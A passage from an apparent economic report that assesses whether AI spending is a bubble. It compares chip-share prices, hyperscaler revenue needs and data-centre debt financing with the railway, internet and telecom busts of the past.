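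AI clearly meets the conditions on uncertainty and on a persuasive story. Pure plays used to be scarce, because the leading AI labs were private and the hyperscalers also sold advertising, software or groceries. That has been changing since CoreWeave listed its shares in 2025, and Anthropic filed to do the same in the autumn of 2026. Its listing would let small investors buy shares directly in an AI lab. But the four conditions describe where bubbles tend to form, not whether a price is too high. Goldfarb and Kirsch also judged past technologies already knowing how each had turned out.

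### AI share prices

In January 2026, the American broadcaster NPR asked Greenwood to apply his clues to AI. Guo (2026) reported in *Are we in an AI bubble?* that Greenwood found the shares expensive relative to earnings, though less so than at the peaks of past bubbles. Volatility had risen in parts of the market, but prices were not accelerating much. He called it an "early bubble" but warned that the clues were far from certain.

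Several of the clues have since become stronger. The PHLX index of chip shares rose 87% in about nine months, from 7,083 at the end of 2025 to a close of 13,218 on October 6, according to figures in EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026) and *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). The index needed a gain of only 7% between October 2024 and the end of 2025 to have doubled in two years, and chip shares rose by much more than that. It probably also beat the market by 100%, which would make it a run-up by Greenwood's rule. New share sales were growing too. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted JPMorgan analysts who saw "rapidly increasing equity supply" and a high probability of a flash crash. They expected the market's biggest gains to remain highly concentrated in AI shares.

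By December 2 the index had fallen 27% from its October 6 close. It climbed back above 10,000 the next day, then lost 6.4% on December 4 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). To meet Greenwood's definition of a crash, it would have to close at about 7,930 or lower, and it was still well above that level.

Comparisons with 2000 depend largely on the measure used. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SanDisk Up 558% This Year* (2026) calculated in May that the ten best performers among the Nasdaq's 100 leading companies had gained an average of 784% in a year, compared with 622% for the equivalent ten in March 2000. However, the ten biggest gains are weak evidence about the other 90 companies, and the 2026 winners had real sales. Micron, which makes memory chips, expected revenue of $107 billion in 2026, up from $15.5 billion in 2023.

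Strong earnings can be part of a bubble. Suppose a chip maker spends 20 on producing chips and sells them for 60 to a cloud company, which spreads the cost over six years. In the first year, the chip maker reports a profit of 40 and the cloud company reports an expense of 10. Their combined profits rise by 30 before any customer has used the chips. While spending keeps growing, shares can look cheap relative to profits that depend entirely on that spending. Suppliers who invest in their own customers can inflate revenue further.

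John Higgins of the research firm Capital Economics raised a similar worry in March. *One AI bubble has already burst* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported his view that the bubble in AI share prices was already over but that a rarer kind, in AI earnings, was still growing. Chip shares then climbed steeply until October, so his first claim was premature, at least for chip shares.

### How much revenue the spending needs

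Share prices aside, the builders need enough revenue to recover what they spend. If a company spends K on equipment that lasts n years, wants a yearly return of r, and keeps a share m of its revenue after electricity, staff and other running costs, then

revenue needed each year = K / (m × [1/(1+r) + 1/(1+r)² + … + 1/(1+r)ⁿ])

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, the middle of their latest range. Suppose everything they buy lasts six years, they keep 60% of revenue after running costs, and they want a 10% annual return. At that rate, $1 a year for six years is worth $4.36 today, so they would need about $280 billion of revenue a year from this spending for six years, or 38 cents a year for each dollar spent.

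The amount the companies need each year depends heavily on how long their assets last. If the equipment earned money for only three years, they would need about $490 billion a year. If a third of the spending went on buildings and power equipment that last 20 years, they would need about $235 billion. Some of the spending is also unrelated to AI, which lowers the figure further.

The two largest AI labs do not yet earn that much. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic's was running at about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Their combined $131 billion is a little under half of what a single year's spending requires. This total is generous because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full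 and OpenAI does not. But it leaves out what the many businesses that run AI themselves pay to rent computing power, and any extra advertising revenue that AI brings to Meta and Alphabet.

Cloud revenue gives a more favourable comparison. Amazon's cloud business took in $33 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and Google's took in $15.2 billion, while Microsoft's Azure earned over $75 billion in the year to June 2025. At the growth rates each company reported for the following year, the three together added about $150 billion in yearly revenue. Under the same assumptions, the five hyperscalers' capital spending of $380 billion in 2025 required about $145 billion in yearly revenue, so revenue growth roughly kept up with the previous year's capital spending.

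Spending and revenue match less closely than they appear to, because the comparison includes spending by Meta and Oracle but not their revenue, and not all of the cloud growth came from AI. Adding cloud revenue to the labs' revenue would also count some money twice, since the labs pay much of theirs to the cloud companies. The comparison still gives a useful benchmark for 2027. To justify the equipment bought in 2026, growth in yearly revenue would have to nearly double, from about $150 billion to $280 billion.

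### Contracted orders

Cloud companies point to signed contracts as evidence of future revenue. Anthropic's filing for its share listing gives a rare view of such contracts from the customer's side. The company has agreed to buy or lease $900.9 billion of capacity, nearly all of it for computing, under contracts that run as late as 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

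Anthropic's current revenue would cover the first year's payments but leave little for staff and other costs. After that, the payments due by 2030 average about $117 billion a year, nearly one and a half times that revenue. The contracts therefore show that Anthropic expects rapid growth, but they are not independent evidence that its customers will provide it. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, noted that the same filing included a warning that growth might slow sharply.

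### The case that AI is a bubble

People who believe AI is a bubble can accept that the technology works and that revenue is growing fast. They argue that spending has committed the industry to growth that few companies have ever achieved. If the four companies held their spending at $730 billion a year, by the sixth year they would need about $1.7 trillion in yearly revenue from equipment still in use. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, but its revenue barely changed between September and November. Competition could also keep firms building until there is too much capacity.

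There is some historical support for the idea that a bubble can be recognised before it bursts. The investment firm GMO (2026) studied more than 300 cases in which prices had risen two standard deviations above their long-run trend. It found that prices in large, developed stock markets had always fallen back to the old trend, except in the American market since its peak in December 2021. That exception weakens the rule for the market in question. GMO also found a few cases outside these markets, such as oil after 1970, in which the trend itself had changed.

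### The case that it is not

The opposing case begins with how quickly AI is improving. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model. If AI can do a growing share of paid work, the market for it is much larger than today's software budgets, and past revenue is a poor guide to what customers will pay. Benchmark scores do not show whether customers will pay, but revenue has also risen. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter and was profitable on an adjusted basis (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). Few of the internet companies that failed after 2000 had comparable results.

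Computing capacity is also scarce, whereas a glut would leave chips idle. In October, Microsoft lowered its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes the cut to outside suppliers delivering capacity late, not to weak demand.

However, the scarcity of computing power is weaker evidence against a bubble than it seems. Some of the demand comes from labs spending investors' money, and customers who fear a shortage tend to order early and in larger quantities than they need. The shortage also shows only that capacity is too small at today's prices. Equipment bought in 2026 has to earn its return over several years, during which the supply of computing power will be much larger.

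On this evidence, chip shares come closest to the historical pattern of a bubble, with a very steep rise in price, more sales of new shares and high volatility. The evidence on data-centre spending is more evenly balanced, because revenue roughly kept up with construction in 2025 but has not yet had to support construction in 2026. The most informative period will be when the delayed capacity opens. If cloud revenue then grows faster, the shortage of capacity was holding it back. If growth slows as new data centres open, demand was weaker than the orders suggested.

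## How the railway, internet and telecom booms ended

The harm done by a bust depended in large part on who had supplied the money and what they owed to others, not just on how far share prices fell. The Nasdaq index lost 78% of its value after March 2000, but the United States had a mild recession. In 1873, the failure of one American bank that had lent too much to a railroad started a panic, and the slump that followed lasted more than five years.

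### British railways in the 1840s

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843, most of it begun during a speculative boom in the mid-1830s. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) showed that this boom eventually made money for its investors. Promoters of new lines promised further profits. *Leveraging the British Railway Mania* (Campbell, 2010) found that the prospectuses of 85 new companies encouraged investors to expect average dividends of 7.9% a year on the money they paid in. Every line needed approval from Parliament, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010).

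Nearly all the money came from individuals, who bought *partly paid shares*. These shares were leveraged even when the buyer had borrowed nothing. Suppose a share costs £50, of which the buyer pays £5 now and owes £45 in later instalments, known as calls. If investors come to think the finished line will be worth £55 a share, the £5 stake is worth £10. If they think it will be worth £45, the stake is worth nothing, and the owner still owes £45.

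The small deposits made the boom look more spectacular than it was. Shares in new companies beat the market by an average of 107% on their first day of trading in 1845, but Campbell calculates that the gain would have been only about 7% if buyers had paid in full. The deposits also let investors commit to far more building than they could afford. By the end of 1845, 186 new companies had listed their shares, but investors had paid only £15.6 million of the £158 million they had promised, enough to build fewer than 19 of the companies' lines.

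Share prices fell by 18% between mid-October and the end of November 1845, as interest rates rose and the harvest disappointed. Most of the calls for cash came over the next three years, and shareholders who had no spare money had to sell some shares to pay the calls on others. Campbell studied 971 calls and found that a company's shares fell by an average of 9.7% relative to the market in the week of a call. Over five weeks, the fall was only 4.7%. That partial recovery suggests that many shareholders sold because they needed cash, not because they had learned anything bad about the company. Most shareholders kept paying, even when the call was larger than the share was worth. In one of Campbell's estimates, shareholders left 19% of such calls unpaid, compared with 8.5% of the others.

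The lines then opened and disappointed investors. The table compares what promoters had told investors with what the lines achieved, using figures from Odlyzko's 2010 study and *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012).

| | Promised | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building a mile | £20,000 | at least £30,000 |
| Yearly revenue per mile | £2,000 | about £1,250 |
| Share of revenue spent on running costs | 40% | 50% |
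| Yearly profit as a share of building cost | 6% | 2% |

The last row follows from the others and agrees well with Campbell's finding that dividends on the new lines had fallen to 1.9% by the end of 1850. An index of railway shares lost 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Charlotte Brontë, who had put much of her small inheritance into one line, watched shares issued at £50 rise to £120 and then fall to £20. George Hudson, who ran that line and several of the largest others, had committed accounting fraud, and much of the public blamed him. Odlyzko thinks dishonest accounts only hid the poor returns for a while. Well-run companies suffered too, because they had also built and bought new branches.

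Historians still disagree about whether investors should have known better. Campbell estimates that new railways needed to pay dividends of only about 5.2% to justify their highest share prices, when established railways were paying up to 7.2%. On that comparison, the shares were not obviously too expensive. Odlyzko questions whether there would be enough traffic for the whole network. Parliament approved nearly 9,800 miles of railway between 1844 and 1848. At the promised revenue of £2,000 a mile, these would have added almost £20 million a year to the £9 million that railways earned in 1845. Total revenue would have had to triple within a few years, but in 1850 it was only about £14 million. Both historians can be right, because the forecast for a single line can be reasonable even if there isn't enough traffic for every line to meet its forecast.

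The railway mania is also a test of Pástor and Veronesi's idea that shares fall when a successful technology makes everyone's income depend on it. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, found little evidence that this explained the rise and fall of railway share prices. They also dispute the belief that the losers were mostly amateurs in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012).

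A severe banking panic struck Britain in the autumn of 1847, when railway building was absorbing 6.7% of national income. A parliamentary committee listed railway spending among the causes. The government ended the panic by telling the Bank of England that it could break the legal limit on issuing banknotes, and railway construction continued. Railway shares reached their lowest point two years later without a second panic. In *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025), William Quinn, who co-wrote a history of bubbles, says that a burst bubble does limited damage when banks have stayed out of it, as they largely did in the 1840s. The panic of 1847 complicates that account, because banks could suffer even without owning railway shares when millions of pounds of calls on shareholders for further payment fell due at once.

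### American railroads in 1873

American railroads offered to open the West to farms and towns. The Northern Pacific planned a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast through land where few settlers lived, so most of its traffic could come only after it had built the track. The federal government encouraged such companies by giving them land along their routes.

British railway investors had bought mostly shares, but American railroads relied heavily on bonds, many of which they sold in Europe. A railroad that earns less than expected can cut its dividend, but it must pay its bondholders full interest or default.

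Jay Cooke & Company, a bank that had become famous by selling government bonds to ordinary savers during the Civil War, agreed to sell the Northern Pacific's bonds. When buyers became scarce, the bank lent the railroad its own funds, including depositors' money. A stock-market crash in Vienna in May 1873 made European investors even more cautious. On September 18, Jay Cooke & Company closed. Depositors rushed to withdraw money from other banks, and about a hundred of them failed or stopped paying out. The New York Stock Exchange shut for ten days.

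The defaults that followed were the worst in American history by one measure. Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate Bond Default Risk*, divided the face value of the bonds that got into trouble each year by the face value of all bonds issued by American companies outside finance. The yearly rates for 1873 to 1875 add up to 35.9%, compared with 12.9% for the worst three years of the Great Depression. If lenders recovered half their money, which is the study's rough assumption for its whole period, they lost about 18% of the value of the market.

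The railroad defaults only partly explain why the American economy kept shrinking until 1879, because falling prices and a change in monetary policy also contributed. Giesecke and colleagues found only a weak correlation between waves of default and recessions over 143 years, which is another reason for caution about blaming the defaults. In 1873, though, the defaults hit the banks immediately, and frightened banks cut off credit to firms that had nothing to do with railroads.

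Courts placed many bankrupt railroads under managers who kept the trains running while creditors negotiated. The Northern Pacific went bankrupt in 1875 and completed its line in 1883. The United States had 30,000 miles of track in 1860 and more than 350,000 by 1910.

### Internet shares in 2000

Internet companies promised to sell to customers everywhere without the expense of shops. Many of their managers believed that the first company to win a market would keep it, which made early losses look like a sensible investment. A grocer such as Webvan could build warehouses in one city after another before showing that any of them could make a profit.

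The companies raised money mostly by selling shares, first to venture capital funds and then to the public. Lenders had little reason to take part because most of the companies had no profits to pay interest with and would leave little to sell if they failed.

No single event clearly caused the crash. Ten days after the peak in March 2000, the financial weekly *Barron's* calculated that at least 51 of 207 internet companies could run out of cash within a year. Such companies could survive only by selling more shares, and lower prices made that harder. Pets.com listed its shares in February 2000 and announced its closure in November. Webvan lasted until July 2001. Amazon had raised nearly $700 million in February 2000 by selling bonds that holders could exchange for shares, so it had cash when others did not, and it survived a fall of more than 90% in its share price.

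Shareholders bore nearly all the losses, which ran to trillions of dollars across the American stock market. The Nasdaq index did not regain its 2000 peak until 2015. Few of the internet companies owed enough to endanger a bank. The recession of 2001 lasted eight months, although employment kept falling until 2003. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, helped limit the downturn by cutting its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% within a year. Some economists think that low rates then helped to inflate the housing boom, in which case they postponed some of the damage.

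### Telecom networks from 1996 to 2002

The telecom boom overlapped with the internet boom, but telecom companies borrowed heavily to dig trenches and lay cable. The boom began with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which removed most of the barriers that had long kept American local and long-distance telephone companies out of each other's markets. The Act also required the old local monopolies to lease parts of their networks to newcomers. Dozens of new carriers entered, and other countries opened their markets soon afterwards.

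The newcomers also had a forecast of extremely fast growth. For years, executives, officials and analysts repeated that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko found that it was growing by about 100% a year, which is still very fast. Over four years, traffic that doubles every year grows 16-fold, while traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 25,000-fold.

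Internet traffic did double every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, when the public first went online in large numbers. Growth then slowed, but the United States Department of Commerce still published the faster rate in April 1998. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list of network engineers, traced the claim to UUNET, a large internet carrier owned by the telecom company WorldCom. In a later message, Odlyzko explained that UUNET's executives had mostly meant the capacity of their own network, not traffic on the whole internet. Few people who repeated the figure kept that distinction. Reed Hundt, a former head of the federal agency that regulates telecoms, wrote that data traffic was still doubling every 90 days in 1999. Only the carriers had good data on traffic, and a high estimate helped them raise money.

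Telecom companies raised money mainly by selling bonds and shares and by borrowing from banks. Equipment makers, above all Lucent, also lent to them. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in November 2002 that telecom firms worldwide had borrowed more than $1 trillion between 1998 and 2001. Odlyzko estimates that long-distance fibre in the United States cost about $100 billion. European mobile companies spent a similar sum just on the right to use radio frequencies.

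Most of the cost of a fibre route is for permission to dig and the digging. The glass is cheap, so carriers sensibly laid many more strands in each trench than they expected to need soon. But Qwest, Level 3, Williams and others all dug their own national routes, often between the same cities and alongside the networks that AT&T, Sprint and WorldCom already had. By common estimates, less than 5% of the fibre in the ground was carrying traffic in 2001. That figure exaggerates the waste, because the spare strands had cost little and the expensive mistake was digging duplicate trenches.

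Meanwhile, engineers found ways to send many colours of light down one strand of fibre, each carrying its own stream of data. Odlyzko estimated in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* that the length of long-distance fibre in the United States grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while the amount of data each strand could carry grew 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold. Traffic that doubled every year would have grown 16-fold in that time.

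Prices collapsed because serving another customer costs almost nothing once the cable is in the ground, so a carrier with an empty network gains from a sale at almost any price. On some busy routes, the price of capacity fell by around 90% within a few years. Suppose a carrier takes in 100 a year, spends 40 on running the network and owes 50 in interest. Its traffic then doubles, as it had hoped, but the price per unit falls by 60%. Revenue drops to 80, and the 40 left after running costs no longer covers the interest, a position Minsky called Ponzi finance.

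Many carriers already needed new money every year. As share prices dropped in 2000, investors in risky bonds became reluctant to supply it. Smaller companies failed first. The wireless carrier Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, soon after Lucent stopped lending to it. Large companies with good reputations could still borrow. In May 2001, WorldCom sold nearly $12 billion of bonds, then the largest such sale by an American company.

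Global Crossing, founded in 1997, had laid cable under the Atlantic and Pacific and connected cities in 27 countries. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion. Singapore Technologies Telemedia, a state-owned company, eventually paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganised business, a price that valued all its shares at about $400 million. Creditors received the remaining shares and some cash and notes, but most bondholders recovered only a few cents on the dollar.

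WorldCom followed in July 2002 with debts of $41 billion, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. It had grown by buying other companies, including the long-distance carrier MCI. As prices fell, its managers hid the damage by recording billions of dollars in running costs as investment in equipment. These costs were payments to other carriers for the use of their lines, and they should have been deducted from profit at once rather than gradually over many years. Investigators eventually found about $11 billion of false entries. As with Hudson's railways, the fraud misled investors about the losses, but the glut of capacity would have hurt WorldCom anyway. Most of its bondholders received about 36 cents on the dollar in new bonds and shares.

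The extra capacity survived bankruptcy. WorldCom came out of bankruptcy in 2004 as MCI, with the same network and less than $6 billion of debt. Without most of its old interest payments, it could charge prices that its surviving rivals struggled to match. A company's bankruptcy can therefore cause losses for lenders to its sound competitors.

Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told the Senate in July 2002 that the telecom industry had lost nearly 500,000 jobs and about $2 trillion in market value. Equipment makers also suffered badly, because carriers with unused network capacity had no reason to order more equipment.

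### Why some busts do more damage than others

Suppose investors put 100 into a network that turns out to be worth 60. If shareholders supplied everything, they lose 40 and nobody defaults. If a lender supplied 80 of the 100, it loses 20, and the harm depends on what it owes to others. A pension fund owes most of its pensions many years from now and has time to adjust. A bank that raised 72 of the 80 from depositors is insolvent. Of these three cases, only the bank's failure is likely to start a run, because its depositors can all demand their money immediately.

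*Leveraged Bubbles*, which the economists Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor published in 2015, is the best-known test of whether credit makes the difference. It covers 17 advanced economies since 1870. The economists counted a rise in share or house prices as a bubble if, after inflation, prices went more than one standard deviation above their trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years. They sorted recessions by whether a bubble had come first and by whether bank lending had been growing faster or slower than average. For each group they then estimated

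change in GDP per person h years after the peak = typical change for that group + effect of earlier economic conditions

separately for each year h from one to five. This traces an average path out of each kind of recession without assuming what shape the path should have.

Recessions after share bubbles with slow credit growth were not much worse than ordinary ones. Fast credit growth made the recessions deeper and the recoveries slower. Housing bubbles with fast credit growth did the most harm, and five years later those economies were still well behind a normal recovery. Bubbles with credit booms also made a financial crisis more likely.

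These are averages over a modest number of episodes, and governments and central banks responded differently to each. The study can help explain which bubbles are dangerous, but it does not provide the way to identify one in advance that Fama demands, because its definition of a bubble requires prices to have fallen already.

The internet bust fits these results well. Telecom looks like an exception, because carriers borrowed enormous sums and defaulted on many of their debts without causing a banking crisis. Fewer than two dozen American banks failed between 2001 and 2003. One reason for the apparent exception is that the study measures bank lending across a whole economy, while telecom companies had sold much of their debt as bonds to insurers, pension funds and mutual funds. Greenspan also said banks had used contracts to pass the risk on their telecom loans to other institutions, most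 of which had less debt of their own. Bondholders lost heavily, but the losses were spread widely and were small compared with the mortgage market that failed a few years later.

Heavy borrowing ruins the borrowers and costs their lenders money, but the telecom case shows that a severe bust also requires lenders who cannot absorb the loss or wait it out. Passing the risk to others does not guarantee safety. In 2008, similar contracts concentrated mortgage losses in a few firms, including the insurer AIG, that could not pay. As AI companies turn from their own cash to borrowing, who the final lenders are matters at least as much as how much the companies borrow.

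### Whether bubbles build useful things

Companies bought the cheap fibre. In 2004, the Indian carrier VSNL agreed to pay $130 million for an undersea network that had cost the American company Tyco more than $2 billion. Level 3, which had narrowly survived, bought several competitors and in 2011 acquired Global Crossing. Google was buying unused fibre by 2005 to connect its data centres. Traffic from online video and cloud computing later filled many of these cables.

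Some economists conclude that bubbles are useful. Carlota Perez argues in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that major technologies spread in two periods. In the first, financiers chasing quick gains pay for new infrastructure far ahead of demand. In the second, which follows a crash, established businesses and governments put that infrastructure to wider use, and society gets most of the benefits. William Janeway, a venture capitalist and economist, argues in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* that nobody can calculate the return on a truly new technology, so careful investors will fund too little of it. He is much less forgiving of bubbles that banks finance or that leave nothing productive behind.

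Careful investors might build too little because innovators keep little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, as Harford recounts, with the rest going mostly to consumers. Odlyzko, who is harsh about the railway mania, grants that it is easy to argue that the mania helped the British economy as a whole.

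But the useful assets that survive have to be weighed against what else the labour and materials could have produced. A low resale price does not recover the resources that went into a redundant trench. Investors in a bubble also tend to fund projects that fit the popular story. Carriers dug parallel routes between big cities while the connections to people's homes remained slow, and in 2001 only about one American household in ten had broadband. In Britain, railway promoters planned competing lines between the same towns. Quinn told Harford that this left the country with an inefficient network that still causes problems. The economic historian Mark Casson has estimated that about 13,000 miles of well-planned railway could have done the work of the 20,000 that Britain eventually built. Odlyzko rightly calls that hindsight, though governments in much of continental Europe did plan their main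 lines at the time.

Building too early has a cost even if every asset is eventually used. Suppose a cable costs 100 today but nobody will need it for five years. At 8% annual interest, 68 invested now would pay for the same cable then, so waiting saves 32. For equipment whose price falls by 20% a year, 22 would be enough, so waiting saves 78. Building early is worthwhile for society only if people gain more from having the asset sooner than waiting would save. The case for building early is stronger for tunnels and fibre, which last for decades, than for chips, which lose value much faster.

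A telecom industry that expanded more slowly could probably have provided much the same service. Most of the growth in potential capacity came from better equipment at the ends of the fibre, which increased each strand's capacity 100-fold while traffic grew about 16-fold. Carriers could have added that equipment to many existing routes and dug new ones as those filled up. The boom's many orders may have helped pay for the equipment's development, which would justify some of the spending on optical research but hardly the digging of a third or fourth trench between the same two cities.

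## How AI data centres and chips are paid for

A 200-megawatt data-centre campus, which uses about as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, costs roughly $8.2 billion to build and equip. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) divides this into $2.2 billion for the buildings, $0.4 billion for power connections, and $5.6 billion for chips and other computing equipment.

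Hyperscalers have bought much of the equipment with their own money, while outside lenders have financed many of the buildings. This makes average debt figures misleading. In 2025, Morgan Stanley projected that debt would cover about 40% of the investment, but Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that loans often cover 70–80% of the cost of the buildings and their power supply.

Morgan Stanley also expected company bonds to supply only about $200 billion between 2025 and 2028. But the hyperscalers sold $109 billion of bonds in 2025 and another $152 billion in the first four and a half months of 2026, according to Eufinger and Sakasai (2026) in the IESE Insight article *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk*. Some of that money may have gone to other purposes, but the companies turned to the bond market much faster than the bank had expected.

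### Five layers of debt

Hepp's article for Chicago Booth sorts about $1.07 trillion of AI debt into five layers. The table lists them roughly from safest to riskiest.

| Layer | Amount | What repays the lender | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' bonds | $520 billion | The company's whole income | Firmest, because the bonds are public |
| Project and data-centre finance | $250 billion | Rent from one site | Approximate |
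| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion | Income from particular assets, often a pool of them | Approximate |
| Private credit | $200 billion | Varies from loan to loan | Hepp's own estimate, not an observed total |
| Specialist compute providers' loans secured on chips and other assets | $35 billion | Customers' payments, then the sale of the assets | Approximate |

A hyperscaler's bond is the safest of these claims because the whole company is liable for it. Meta, for example, owes its bondholders interest even if one of its data centres stands empty. Heavy borrowing has still made it more expensive for hyperscalers to issue new bonds. Lagarde (2026), the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), told members of the European Parliament in November that the hyperscalers' borrowing costs had risen in both dollars and euros. She added that the effects on similar companies'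 bonds had been small and temporary.

In project finance, the borrower is usually a company that owns one site, and the lender depends on that site's rent. These loans fall due much sooner than the hyperscalers' bonds, which creates *refinancing risk*, the risk that a borrower cannot replace a loan when it falls due. Suppose a developer borrows 80 for three years to build a data centre. The building opens on time and the tenant pays its rent, but lenders have become nervous and will now lend only 65. The developer has to find the other 15 or default.

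Asset-backed securities are bonds repaid from the income of a pool of assets. Creating and selling them is called *securitisation*. The seller usually divides the bonds into classes. If a pool is expected to bring in 100, senior investors might have a claim on the first 70 and junior investors on the next 30. If the pool brings in only 80, the senior investors still receive their 70, while the junior investors receive 10 and lose two-thirds of what they expected. A lender who plans to sell a loan into such a pool has less reason to check the borrower carefully. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early work by Gete and Mercader, who argue that this kind of lending is emerging in data-centre mortgages.

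*Private credit* consists of loans that investment funds and insurers make directly, outside banks and the public bond market. The parties negotiate these loans in private and often publish little about them, so Hepp had to estimate the total. He left out loans and guarantees that suppliers give their customers because nobody can measure them reliably.

Later official figures are higher. The Federal Reserve estimated that public debt tied to advanced computing had passed $1.1 trillion by October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). Borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of this debt so far that year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. It made up about 31% of new investment-grade bonds (those rated relatively safe) from companies outside finance, up from less than 6%.

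The Federal Reserve's figures and Hepp's cover different debts, so the difference between them is a poor measure of growth. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains that the Federal Reserve includes private securities that large institutions can trade among themselves but excludes some other private placements. The total for all AI debt would therefore be higher than $1.1 trillion, by an unknown amount.

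### Leases that have not begun

The hyperscalers have also signed leases on data centres that are not yet in use. The rating agency S&P put these leases at about $675 billion. Hepp leaves them out of the five layers, which count only *funded debt*, money that a lender has already lent. A company that leases an unfinished building has promised to pay rent but has not yet received anything, and under American accounting rules the lease becomes a liability on its balance sheet only when the building is ready for it to use.

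Adding the leases to the debt would also count some money twice. Suppose a hyperscaler agrees to pay 10 a year for 15 years, and the developer borrows 80 against this promise and repays the loan out of the rent. Adding 150 of rent to 80 of debt gives 230, but the hyperscaler will pay only 150. Even 150 overstates the burden, because the rent is spread over 15 years. At a discount rate of 6%, it is worth about 97 on the day the lease begins.

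The hyperscaler must still pay the rent, and the developer's lenders rely on its promise to do so, much as they would if they had lent to the hyperscaler directly. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, called such arrangements "shadow borrowing" in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). The BIS also noted that banks provide funding lines to the separate companies that own the assets, so banks can be involved even when private funds supply most of the money.

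The totals grow further when they include promises to buy equipment, electricity and computing capacity. In November 2026, the ECB estimated that eight companies had more than $4 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments as of mid-2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). This was well above the liabilities on their balance sheets. The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion for seven companies, made up of over $1 trillion in leases that had not begun and over $2 trillion in purchase contracts and guarantees. Part of the difference may be because the ECB included Anthropic and the Federal Reserve did not.

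Both central banks' figures are totals of future payments. They don't measure how much the companies stand to lose, because a company that pays for chips gets chips in return. The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the Federal Reserve's total from company filings. It found that most of the total was the seven firms' own leases and orders, and only about 4% was guarantees for other companies.

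These commitments are risky because the companies must meet them even if the income to pay for them falls short. The ECB warned that if AI earnings disappointed, the debt behind the construction would still gradually appear on the companies' balance sheets. A hyperscaler could stop signing new leases as soon as demand weakened, but its reported liabilities would keep rising for several years as buildings under existing leases opened.

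### Hyperion, one campus and its debt

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how a company can use a data centre without owning most of it or borrowing to build it. The planned campus would have about two gigawatts of capacity and cost around $30 billion. In October 2025 Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, an investment firm that specialises in private credit, for about $2.5 billion, and kept the other 20%.

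The borrower is Beignet, a *special purpose vehicle* (a separate company set up to own an asset and carry the debt that paid for it). Beignet sold $27 billion of bonds that mature in 2049. Debt covers about 90% of the project's cost, so a fall of just over 10% in the value of the campus would wipe out the owners' stake. Few lenders would accept so thin a margin if they had only the campus to rely on, but S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta itself, because Meta's promises support them.

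Meta is the only tenant. Van Nieuwerburgh describes the arrangement as five leases of four years each, starting in 2029, when the campus should open. At the end of each lease, Meta can give up all or part of the campus. The owners then put that part up for sale, and if it sells for less than a minimum value set in the contract, Meta has to pay the difference under a *residual value guarantee*. For example, if the minimum for one part of the campus is 10 and a buyer pays 6, Meta owes 4. If a buyer pays 11, Meta owes nothing.

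The guarantee gives lenders most of the protection of a 20-year lease. It is most likely to cost Meta money in bad times, because Meta would probably leave when it had too much computing capacity, and other companies might have too much at the same time. Meta could probably afford to pay, but the same guarantee from a weaker tenant would be worth much less to a lender.

While the campus is under construction, Meta's liabilities do not include the $27 billion of debt, which belongs to Beignet, or the future rent and the guarantee. Once Meta moves in, it will have to record the rent for the first four years. American accounting rules require it to include later leases only if it is reasonably certain to renew them, and the guarantee only to the extent that it will probably have to pay. Van Nieuwerburgh objects that Meta must either renew or leave, so one of the two obligations is certain to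 arise. That is slightly too strong, since leaving would cost Meta nothing if the campus sold for more than the minimum, but the balance sheet clearly omits some of Meta's commitments.

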